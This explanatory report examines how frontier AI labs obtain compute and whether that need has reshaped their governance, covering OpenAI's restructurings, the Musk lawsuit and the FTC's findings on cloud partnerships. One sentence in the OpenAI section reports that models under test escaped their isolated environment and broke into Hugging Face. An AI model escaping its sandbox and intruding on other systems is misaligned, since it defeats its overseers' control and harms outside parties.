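# Compute as a priority at AI labs and its effect on how they are governed

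## How AI labs get computing power and how they are governed

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and the chips and data centres that supply it. Frontier labs, the companies and company divisions that build the most capable general models, need a great deal of it. The five with the most compute are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and xAI, now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX.

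Some AI labs have made commitments that ordinary companies do not make. OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. Anthropic gave a group of outsiders with no financial stake the power to choose some of its directors. Labs have published rules on the safeguards their models need and pledged resources to safety research. But the chips they use cost tens of billions of dollars a year, and whoever pays for them may attach conditions. Observers disagree about whether the need for compute has changed who controls the labs or led them to neglect some of their commitments.

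### What the chips do, and why labs order them early

Most of the chips are GPUs (chiefly from Nvidia and AMD), Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A lab uses them for training, which produces a model from data; for research experiments, which show what is worth training; and for serving, also called inference, which means running the finished model for users. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023) points out that a single answer costs very little, but hundreds of millions of answers can cost more than the training did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, compared OpenAI with the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax and found that final training runs took a small share of research and development compute at all three.

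These uses compete because largely the same chips can handle all of them. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" in its S-1, the registration statement a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, calculated from that filing that serving accounted for at most 27 percent of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving and half to research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Neither set of figures separates safety research from work that makes models more capable, so neither shows safety research's share, which matters most for a safety promise.

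Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that a lab first decides how much compute to buy, and demand then determines how much of it goes to customers and how much is left for research. In his simplified example, a lab buys $100 billion of compute a year. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, "research gets squeezed". If it is lower, the spare chips go to research and the profit disappears.

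Demand is hard to predict because labs have to order computing power so early. Amodei put the wait for a data centre at a year or two, and Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. The wait is longer further up the supply chain. Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon order Nvidia chips years in advance, according to Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works*, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has a near-monopoly on making them.

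A lab can go bankrupt if it overestimates its future revenue and orders too much compute. Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and stood at about $10 billion, annualised, at the start of 2026. If Amodei had assumed that this growth would continue, he could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute, starting at the end of 2027. He said that if revenue had then reached only $800 billion, nothing could have saved the company from bankruptcy. He therefore ordered less and accepted the risk of running short. A lab that orders more compute needs more revenue to pay for it, whatever its researchers learn about safety in the meantime.

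### Ways of getting compute

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that AI developers often rent computing power because building a data centre costs so much up front. The loosest arrangement is cloud rental that either side can end. Anthropic's agreements to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX come close to this, because either company can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in January and March 2027. SpaceX could then take the chips back even if Anthropic still wanted them.

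Cloud providers usually want a firmer promise before they build. Under a take-or-pay commitment, the lab pays for an agreed amount of capacity whether or not it uses it. According to Mint's *Explained*, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon's cloud business by April 2036 or pay the difference. It can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. Sean (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that Anthropic owes its three main clouds at least $276.2 billion, including the minimums for Google and Microsoft.

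Under a chip lease, a lab pays rent on particular machines for a fixed term. The term is five years for the TPU equipment that Anthropic leases from the chip company Broadcom. Broadcom also offers to finance the rent. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes notes of up to $42 billion that pay Anthropic's chip rent, with interest added to the debt instead of falling due in cash. Anthropic therefore gets the chips now and owes Broadcom much of the price later.

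Some suppliers also buy part of the lab. Amazon has invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and has agreed to provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Google has promised up to $20 billion in further financing, which depends partly on revenue targets and on conditions in other compute contracts. Amazon's shares carry no votes, and it has neither a board seat nor a board observer, so any leverage it has comes from the contracts.

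In a chipmaker share deal, the lab receives shares in its supplier, rather than the reverse. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Nvidia Fuel $1 Trillion AI Market With Circular Deals* (2025) reported that OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to deploy tens of billions of dollars' worth of AMD's chips. In return, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, a right to buy shares at a set price. According to *The NVIDIA <-> OpenAI Circular-Funding Web*, by the pseudonymous pq-cybarg, the warrant covers up to 160 million shares, about a tenth of AMD, at one cent each. OpenAI gains the right to buy them in stages as its purchases grow from one gigawatt of chips to six. (A gigawatt is a unit of electrical power, and the industry measures data centres by the power they draw.) The warrant resembles a discount on the chips that grows if AMD's share price rises.

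Finally, a lab or its parent can own the data centres. Google and Meta own most of their AI compute, and xAI built its own site, Colossus, in Memphis. Anthropic has started an intermediate arrangement called Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes how partners find the land and power and run the buildings, while Anthropic leases the compute from them. A lab that owns its data centres no longer depends on a cloud provider, but it still depends on a chipmaker, and a lab inside Google or Meta still has to persuade its parent company to give it the chips.

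Several of these arrangements produce circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a lab that then spends much of the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker pays $10 billion for new shares in a lab, and the lab spends all of it on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, all funded by its own investment. It has $4 billion less cash than before and owns part of the lab, which has in effect paid for its chips in shares. If customers later pay well for the lab's models, both companies do well. If they don't, the chipmaker is left with shares worth little.

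Nvidia's announcement in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI made many investors uneasy for this reason, though Fortune (2025) noted that suppliers in many industries finance their customers to some degree. In July 2026 Nvidia was considering a guarantee of $250 billion for an OpenAI data centre project in Ohio, according to Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026). Jan Frederik Slijkerman, a strategist at the bank ING, told the German broadcaster DW that he saw no systemic risk to the industry because the big technology companies' finances are so strong. Even if he is right, it is still a governance problem that one company can be a lab's supplier, part-owner and lender at once.

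### How much of the world's compute the labs use

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) estimated that the five leading labs together probably used under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world total. The compute not used by the five labs went to smaller developers, recommendation systems like the one behind Instagram's feed, and other kinds of AI.

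In September, Epoch AI published separate estimates of each lab's computing power, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a chip that analysts use as a standard unit.

| Lab | Compute in December 2025 (H100 equivalents, median estimate) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
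| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million chips, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation worldwide under Epoch AI's main estimate. If new chips take six months to go into service instead of three, the world total falls to about 12 million and the labs' share rises to roughly half. The labs' share is therefore likely, but not certain, to be under half, and Epoch AI called the May estimates more tentative than its usual work.

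The labs' share of the world's computing power is also rising. OpenAI's data centre capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20 percent of the world's stock and kept outgrowing it at that rate, they would hold about 80 percent within five years. Epoch AI doubts that the wider economy could sustain this growth for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026.

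Ownership of compute matters more than use in determining who has control. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic owned very little of the compute they used. There are plenty of chips that the leading labs do not use, but to get them, a lab has to make deals with a small number of owners, some of which build rival models.

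### Who governs a lab

In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints and oversees the chief executive, who hires and manages everyone else. Frontier labs have changed this arrangement in several places.

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its board must serve its charitable purpose. If the board fails to do so, a state attorney general can step in. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation controls the company that builds its models. Since October 2025 that company has been a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic has the same legal form, and its certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum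 on Corporate Governance, 2023). Directors of a public benefit corporation may put the public purpose ahead of some profit, but the public has very little power to make them do so, because under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors balance the two.

Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to deal with this weakness. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove directors. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people who have no financial interest in the company and who choose a growing share of the board, eventually a majority. The trustees do not run the company, so their influence depends on whom they choose and on whether those directors will refuse a chief executive who says the company needs a particular deal.

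The board safety committee is closer to daily work. It is a small group of directors who review whether a model is safe to release and can delay the release if the board has given them that power. A published safety policy sets out which tests a lab will run and which safeguards it will use as its models become more capable. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a policy can be the most specific promise a lab makes, but it is also the easiest to change because the lab can revise it itself.

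### Why suppliers of a scarce input gain influence

Organisation theorists studied this problem long before AI labs existed. The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. That dependence grows the more A wants what B controls, and shrinks the more easily A can get it elsewhere. In *The External Control of Organizations*, Pfeffer and Salancik (1978) developed this idea into a general account of how organisations behave, which became resource dependence theory. Its central claim is that organisations tend to comply with whoever controls the resources they cannot do without.

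*Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*, Jaquette's material for students, lists three conditions that determine how far an organisation yields to a supplier: how important the resource is, how much discretion the supplier has over who gets it, and how few alternatives there are. Every organisation needs electricity, but a power company has little influence over its customers because it cannot simply refuse to sell to them. Compute meets all three conditions for Anthropic. It is the company's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, and without it the company has no product. Its cloud providers, which are also its competitors, have discretion over supply, and Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Few other companies could supply capacity on the scale Anthropic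 wants.

*Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) ranks the ways an organisation can respond to dependence on a supplier, from least to most constraining: find other suppliers, form an alliance, offer the supplier a seat on the board, or merge with it. Anthropic has put effort into the first option, building software that moves work between Trainium, TPUs, Nvidia GPUs and AMD GPUs so that no single supplier can stop its work. Suppliers can also depend on their customers. A cloud provider that has built data centres for one large customer has reason to keep that customer in business.

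Within an organisation, power shifts towards the people who can solve its most pressing problem. Nienhüser (2008), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, gives the example of a firm facing major legal changes, whose legal department is likely to gain influence. By the same reasoning, the people who can raise money and sign data centre contracts would gain influence at a lab short of chips, and safety researchers would lose influence without anyone deciding that they should.

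Nienhüser judged resource dependence theory well confirmed by the evidence, but Davis and Cobb were more cautious. Much of the original evidence compared whole industries, and a pattern across industries need not hold for the firms inside them. By the 1990s companies also seldom put major suppliers on their boards, partly because directors owe loyalty to the company they serve. The most important gap for this report, which Nienhüser himself points out, is that the theory describes ways to comply with a powerful supplier and ways to resist, but does not systematically predict when an organisation will do which. The theory gives good reason to expect pressure on a lab, but showing that a lab gave way on a particular promise requires evidence from the record.

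### The crowding-out hypothesis

According to the crowding-out hypothesis, a frontier lab weakened, postponed or dropped a stated commitment to safety or to its mission in order to get or keep compute, and would have kept the commitment, or kept it for longer, if it could have had the compute anyway. The second claim is the harder one to prove. A lab can change its legal form to pay for chips and still keep every promise, in which case compute has changed its governance without crowding out any commitment. A lab can also break a promise for reasons unrelated to chips.

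There are five routes by which it could happen:

- Corporate form. A charity cannot sell shares, so a lab that needs outside capital may turn itself into a company, and its new investors acquire claims that the old form ruled out.
- Rights given to suppliers. In exchange for chips or money, a lab may grant exclusivity, access to its models, a share of revenue or a say in its decisions.
- Allocation inside the lab. When customers want more than the chips can deliver, managers may take compute from safety research, because a delay there costs no revenue this quarter.
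- Executive attention. A chief executive who spends the week on power supply and financing has less time to oversee safety, and may come to judge the company by how fast it builds.
- Choice of funders. A lab that needs a very large sum quickly may accept money or chips from people it had earlier thought unsuitable.

On the opposing view, the same facts mean that a lab may have to make concessions for compute in order to pursue its mission. Safety research on the most capable models requires access to those models, and training and studying them takes compute that few institutions outside the industry have. Vipra and Myers West reported in 2023 that the largest academic model had used 1 percent of the compute used for the largest industry model. A lab that falls behind also loses influence, because competitors have little reason to copy its safety practices and governments have less reason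 to ask its opinion. A lab also cannot stay at the frontier by spending everything on research. Amodei reasoned that a company with no revenue could not raise money or sign compute deals, and so could not buy the next year's chips.

This argument is serious, and for some kinds of research it is plainly correct. But it can be used to excuse almost any concession, because more compute always allows some more research and influence. It is more convincing when a lab can show that the compute it gained went to safety work, or that rivals followed its example, and when the lab could not have obtained the compute by conceding less. The argument is weaker if the concession gave up what the compute was supposed to protect. No contract can settle the underlying disagreement about whether one more careful lab at the frontier makes the race safer or only faster.

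Testing the hypothesis against a particular decision takes four questions:

1. What did the lab promise, in what words, and who could hold it to them?
2. What did the need for compute demand at that moment: how much, how soon, and from whom?
3. What did the lab decide, and what happened to the promise?
4. What else could explain the decision?

The fourth is usually the hardest, because competition for customers, a founder's wish for control, pressure from a government and an honest change of mind about the risks can each produce the same decision as a shortage of chips. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* that Amodei has admitted Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure. That pressure overlaps with the need for compute, since revenue pays for chips, but a lab with all the chips it wanted would still face some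 of it. Dates help to separate the two, because a shortage cannot explain why a lab loosened a promise before the shortage began. Internal documents from the time are better evidence than explanations offered afterwards. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab offer a rough comparison, since their parent companies own large fleets of chips. If those labs loosened similar commitments at about the same time, scarcity of compute becomes a weaker explanation for what OpenAI and Anthropic did.

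## OpenAI's change from a charity to a company that can raise capital

OpenAI's founders set it up as a charity to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a company whose investors could earn only a limited return, and in 2025 it removed the limit. OpenAI said it made both changes because it needed capital. Many of the founders' emails and private notes from 2017 and 2018 have since become public through a lawsuit by Elon Musk, one of the founders. Each side published the passages that helped its case, but the founders wrote them years before the lawsuit, which makes them better evidence of motive than later testimony.

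### What the founders expected to need

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the other founders, first planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever other donors did not. Donations fell far short of $1 billion. OpenAI (2024) said in March 2024 that the charity had received a total of less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors.

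Compute was not the founders' main worry at first. In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, told Musk that large clusters of chips were worth having but mattered less than good ideas from top people. He had changed his mind by June 2017, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published. OpenAI was then training a system to play the video game Dota 2. Researchers across the field had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips, so a big cluster could run an experiment 100 times larger in about the same time. Previously, a big cluster had only let a lab run more experiments at once, so a small lab could keep up with Google. Sutskever thought the smallest cluster a lab needed to compete had grown 10 to 100 times, and he wanted OpenAI to have ten times as many GPUs within two months.

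The following month he sent Musk and Brockman some figures. OpenAI had 600 GPUs and needed 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's two AI labs, had about 100,000. The extra GPUs would cost at most $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run for a year, which a charity with rich donors could afford in 2017. But spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year after that, and he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". This forecast convinced the founders that within a few years they would face a bill they couldn't pay.

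### The talks with Musk

The day after that email, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". Brockman and Sutskever agreed. A week later Brockman set out a plan in three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company for research and hardware from 2018, and a government project at an unknown date. In August OpenAI's system beat leading Dota players in one-on-one matches, and Musk called this "the triggering event" for the next step.

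The talks broke down over control. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, the chief executive job and enough board seats to "unequivocally have initial control", though he said this would change quickly as the board grew. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation for the purpose. Five days later Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also wrote that they did not understand why Altman cared so much about the chief executive title. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying, and ended the discussions. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

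Musk then proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, which according to OpenAI would have brought an immediate budget of $1 billion. The others refused. They also considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, but dropped the idea. In January 2018 Brockman emailed Musk that potential backers had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He also wrote that OpenAI should "try our best to remain a non-profit". Musk left the board in February.

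On 26 December 2018, Elon Musk wrote to his former colleagues that OpenAI had no chance of being relevant beside Google and its lab DeepMind without far more resources. He said even several hundred million dollars would not be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." Nine days earlier, Altman had told him that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even if it grew aggressively.

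### How the capped-profit company worked

OpenAI announced its new structure in March 2019. The lab would have to spend billions of dollars on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff, and OpenAI (2019) said that no existing legal form let it raise that much while still serving its mission. It therefore set up a partnership called OpenAI LP, which took on most of the staff. Investors and employees could hold stakes in the partnership, but each stake had a maximum payout, and anything above that went to the nonprofit.

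OpenAI capped returns for its first round of investors at 100 times the money they put in. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only after receiving $1 billion. If that stake earned $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive $500 million. If it earned $400 million, the investor would keep all of it.

The figure of 100 applied only to that first round, and OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a forum post that collects the public record, quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now". With a cap of eight, the investor in the example would have kept $80 million and the nonprofit would have received $1.42 billion. The post also cites 2023 press reports that the cap would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which OpenAI had not acknowledged.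 At that rate, the cap would double about every four years, and an investment that grew more slowly and had not yet reached its cap would never reach it.

In addition to capping returns, OpenAI gave the nonprofit's board control of the partnership. Only a minority of board members could hold stakes in the partnership, and only members without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about payouts. The partnership's first duty was to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that includes a promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result, and the paperwork opened with this warning in a large purple box.

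On paper, OpenAI could raise money for compute without giving investors a vote or an unlimited claim on profits. The board used its power in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, but he returned within days.

### The recapitalisation of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to become a much more ordinary company. According to Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the plan, the nonprofit would have become a separate philanthropy with no stated role in AI safety. OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control only after the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated in the state, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's, Rob Bonta, supervises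 charities that hold assets in his state.

When the deal closed on 28 October 2025, the company became a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the foundation's stake as 26 percent, then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's as roughly 27 percent. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. Fortune reported that OpenAI contracted the same day to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

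All of these owners now hold ordinary shares, so their returns are no longer capped. The investor in the earlier example would now keep the full $1.5 billion. In exchange, the foundation has a share of the company's value from the first dollar, and a warrant that gives it more shares if the price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. These terms are better for the foundation if OpenAI becomes a large but normal company. But the cap was meant for the case in which AGI makes its owners richer than any company ever has. In that case the foundation has probably given up a great deal, although the warrant returns some of it.

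The attorneys general attached conditions, which Bonta's office wrote into an agreement with OpenAI. The text, which the California Attorney General (2025) signed, includes these:

- On safety and security issues, directors of the company must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, for as long as it holds a special class of shares.
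- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second foundation director must also serve only on the foundation's board.
- California's attorney general must receive 21 days' notice before the foundation agrees to a change of control, a change of mission or a weakening of its special shares.

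These commitments are firmer than a promise in a blog post, since a state can take OpenAI to court over them, but they have gaps. The 21-day provision requires notice but gives no veto, and the foundation's board may decide to give up its special shares. The rule about considering only the mission applies only to safety and security, whereas the 2019 agreement put the duty to the Charter ahead of investors' returns in everything. OpenAI has not published what it counts as safety and security. Directors could plausibly treat a decision to commit hundreds of billions of dollars to data centres as ordinary business, even though it could shape the company's later choices about safety more than any single release.

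It is also unclear whether the foundation acts independently of the company it controls. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company. Kolter's 2026 testimony partly contradicts him, since Kolter said that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. But Not For Private Gain (2026) found in September 2026 that nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, that OpenAI had not yet named the second separate director, and that the committee of part-time directors had no known staff of its own. Two months earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Nobody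 outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs.

### What the trial of Musk's lawsuit showed

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the evidence unclear and let the case go to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported in January 2026. The trial took place in Oakland in April and May.

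Brockman gave the plainest account of compute as a motive, saying that 2017 was "when we realized that's the resource we most needed to grow". He put OpenAI's computing costs at about $30 million in 2017 and an expected $50 billion in 2026, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. That is more than a 1,600-fold increase. The 2026 figure alone is five times what Sutskever had thought AGI might need in total. OpenAI's long-term projection for compute spending rose from $600 billion in February 2026 to $856 billion in July, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*.

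Other witnesses agreed about the need for computing power. AM 870 The Answer's *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, an Associated Press analysis, quotes Sutskever telling jurors that "to make progress in AI, you need a big computer". Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that OpenAI had wanted help with giant data centres full of very expensive computers. Musk made the same argument in his own emails, which are stronger evidence than OpenAI's testimony because they hurt his lawsuit.

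The trial also produced the best evidence that personal gain was a motive for the change. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Musk's lawyers read out a journal entry from August 2017 in which Brockman wrote of the plan, "Financially that would take me to 1-billion dollars". His stake is now worth almost $30 billion. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that in 2017 Altman also gave Brockman a share of Altman's family office, worth $10 million. Brockman also owned shares in the chip company Cerebras while he was urging OpenAI to buy or merge with it. He replied that he had told colleagues about the shares and wanted only fair pay.

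On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its finding and dismissed the claims, including one against Microsoft for aiding the alleged breach. Goldman (2026) noted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. Under the verdict form, jurors were to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late. So no court has decided whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI broke it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly.

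Musk said that he would appeal. Because other parts of the case are still open, he must first either obtain a separate final judgment on these claims, which he requested on 19 May, or wait for the whole case to end. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a law firm's review of events up to August 2026, found that the judge had not granted the request and that Musk had not filed an appeal. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft restricted competition were going ahead, and MLex (2026) reported that a mediator had been appointed in July to seek a settlement. The appeal that some coverage describes as already at the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, comes from a separate xAI lawsuit over trade secrets (International Business Times, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026).

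### Did compute force the change?

The order of events supports OpenAI's account. In 2016 Sutskever considered chips less important than ideas. In June 2017 he decided that OpenAI needed far more chips, and within five weeks he, Brockman and Musk were all discussing a company. Musk is a partial exception because he had written in November 2015, before the launch, that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, though his reason then was staff incentives, not chips. The others chose a charity anyway, and in the emails that OpenAI has published, none of them expresses a wish for a company before the summer of 2017.

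"Forced" is too strong a word for 2017 and 2018, though. In notes from November 2017, which appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need at most $150 million for 2018 and wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster". Even $150 million was more than the charity ever raised in total, so the worry about donations was reasonable. But part of the shortfall came from the quarrel over control. Musk, who by his own estimate had supplied about 70 percent of the cash, stopped his quarterly $5 million payments during 2017.

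OpenAI needed so much compute largely because it was competing with Google, so competition and the need for compute are not really rival explanations for its change of form. In his July email, Sutskever called for the best AI results every year and an "overwhelming hardware advantage". A charity that studied safety on smaller models, or advised governments, would not have needed $10 billion. OpenAI needed it because its founders believed they could influence how AGI turned out only if they helped to build it. Someone who rejects that belief will see the change of form as a choice, even if building AGI did require that much money.

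The need for compute alone cannot explain why the founders turned down both Tesla's $1 billion and Musk's terms. They rejected Musk's terms because, as they told him at the time, no one person should control AGI. They objected to Tesla for other reasons. OpenAI says the team did not want to work there, and Brockman testified that he disliked the plan to do the research in secret and feared that Tesla's self-driving programme would absorb it. The rejection of Musk's terms is evidence against the crowding-out hypothesis for this period, because the founders gave up a quick source of money for compute to protect something they considered part of the mission. It also kept them from losing control to Musk, so it does not prove that they acted only for the mission.

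Personal gain probably played some part. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk in September 2017 that they had let "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" drive their decisions. A list of options in Brockman's notes from November is stronger evidence. A for-profit company with suitable controls came first, and "non-profit w/ lots of funding" came second. The second option would have been enough if money for compute had been the only problem, so some of the case for a company had nothing to do with compute. That part may have been about recruitment rather than personal gain, because OpenAI was losing recruits over pay and a charity cannot offer shares.

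Donations might have kept OpenAI going for a few more years, but they could not have paid for what it became. Musk's lawyer put it to Altman that Stanford had raised over $3 billion in donations in a single year. That would have matched Microsoft's investments of $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021 combined, but it would pay for only about three weeks of OpenAI's compute in 2026. Stanford also has generations of wealthy graduates to ask for money. Musk, who had tried to raise money for OpenAI, reported in 2017 that donors would "run to the hills" at the sight of $10 billion.

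However, charities can and often do own companies. Daniel Hemel, a law professor at New York University who testified for OpenAI, said that most of the largest nonprofits have for-profit affiliates. Musk accepted in court that a for-profit arm could serve the charity without breaking any promise. The need for compute therefore explains well why OpenAI took on investors in 2019. It does not establish which rights OpenAI had to give them, and the 2019 structure withheld most of the important ones.

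The changes of 2025 are harder to justify by the same need. OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control, and would have done so if two state attorneys general had not refused. The nonprofit kept control, and OpenAI still closed a $122 billion funding round in March 2026, so ending that control was evidently not necessary to raise money on a very large scale. It is less clear whether OpenAI needed to remove the profit cap. Investors could buy uncapped shares in rival labs, so the cap may well have become a serious obstacle. But neither attorney general made OpenAI keep it, so it is not known how much OpenAI could have raised with the cap in place.

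## What Microsoft received for supplying OpenAI

OpenAI's 2019 structure gave investors few rights, but Microsoft, its main supplier of compute and largest investor, negotiated more by contract. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023, bringing its total to about $13 billion, according to Quartz (2026). It also built supercomputers for OpenAI and became the only company whose cloud OpenAI could use. Most of the terms stayed secret until a federal inquiry and Musk's lawsuit revealed them.

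### What the Federal Trade Commission found

In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents about three partnerships. Its staff published the results a year later. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) gives these figures, which come from press reports and company statements:

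| Partnership | Cloud provider's investment | Lab's promised spending on that provider's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

The confidential documents showed that all three cloud providers had a financial interest in their lab's success, through equity or a right to profits, and that some also took a share of the lab's revenue. Each lab had to spend much of the provider's investment on that provider's cloud. One provider listed the chance to win a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. One also noted that it was taking little risk, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it internally if the lab ran out of money.

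At least one partnership let the provider's executives advise the lab, and at least one gave the provider advance notice of important decisions. FTC staff cautioned that some providers had used such rights much more than others. A stricter term barred at least one lab from releasing a new model on its own service before launching it on the provider's cloud, and from keeping a substantially better model for its own customers. A lab bound by that term cannot try a model on its own customers first, even for safety reasons.

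The providers also learned a lot about building models. More than one had access to its partner's core technology, such as models, training methods or source code. At least one had employees working inside the lab, and at least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs. In return, the labs got computing power at a discount, sometimes a much larger one than providers advertise.

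Staff reported these terms as findings but described their consequences only as possible, under the heading "areas to watch". One was that exclusivity and spending commitments could make it hard for a lab to change provider. They had some evidence for this. OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, in July 2019 and was apparently still moving 17 months later. Software written for one company's chips often has to be rewritten for another's. But staff did not measure how far any lab was locked in or assess whether the partnerships harmed competition or broke the law.

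All five commissioners voted to let staff publish the report, although two objected to its section on possible consequences. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, told readers to skip that section or read it with "tremendous skepticism", because a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions. Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared his concerns but valued the new detail about the contracts. She suggested that the FTC might later examine whether such contracts restrict free speech. In the FTC's press release, the chair, Lina Khan, went further than her staff by saying that the report showed how partnerships like these "can create lock-in".

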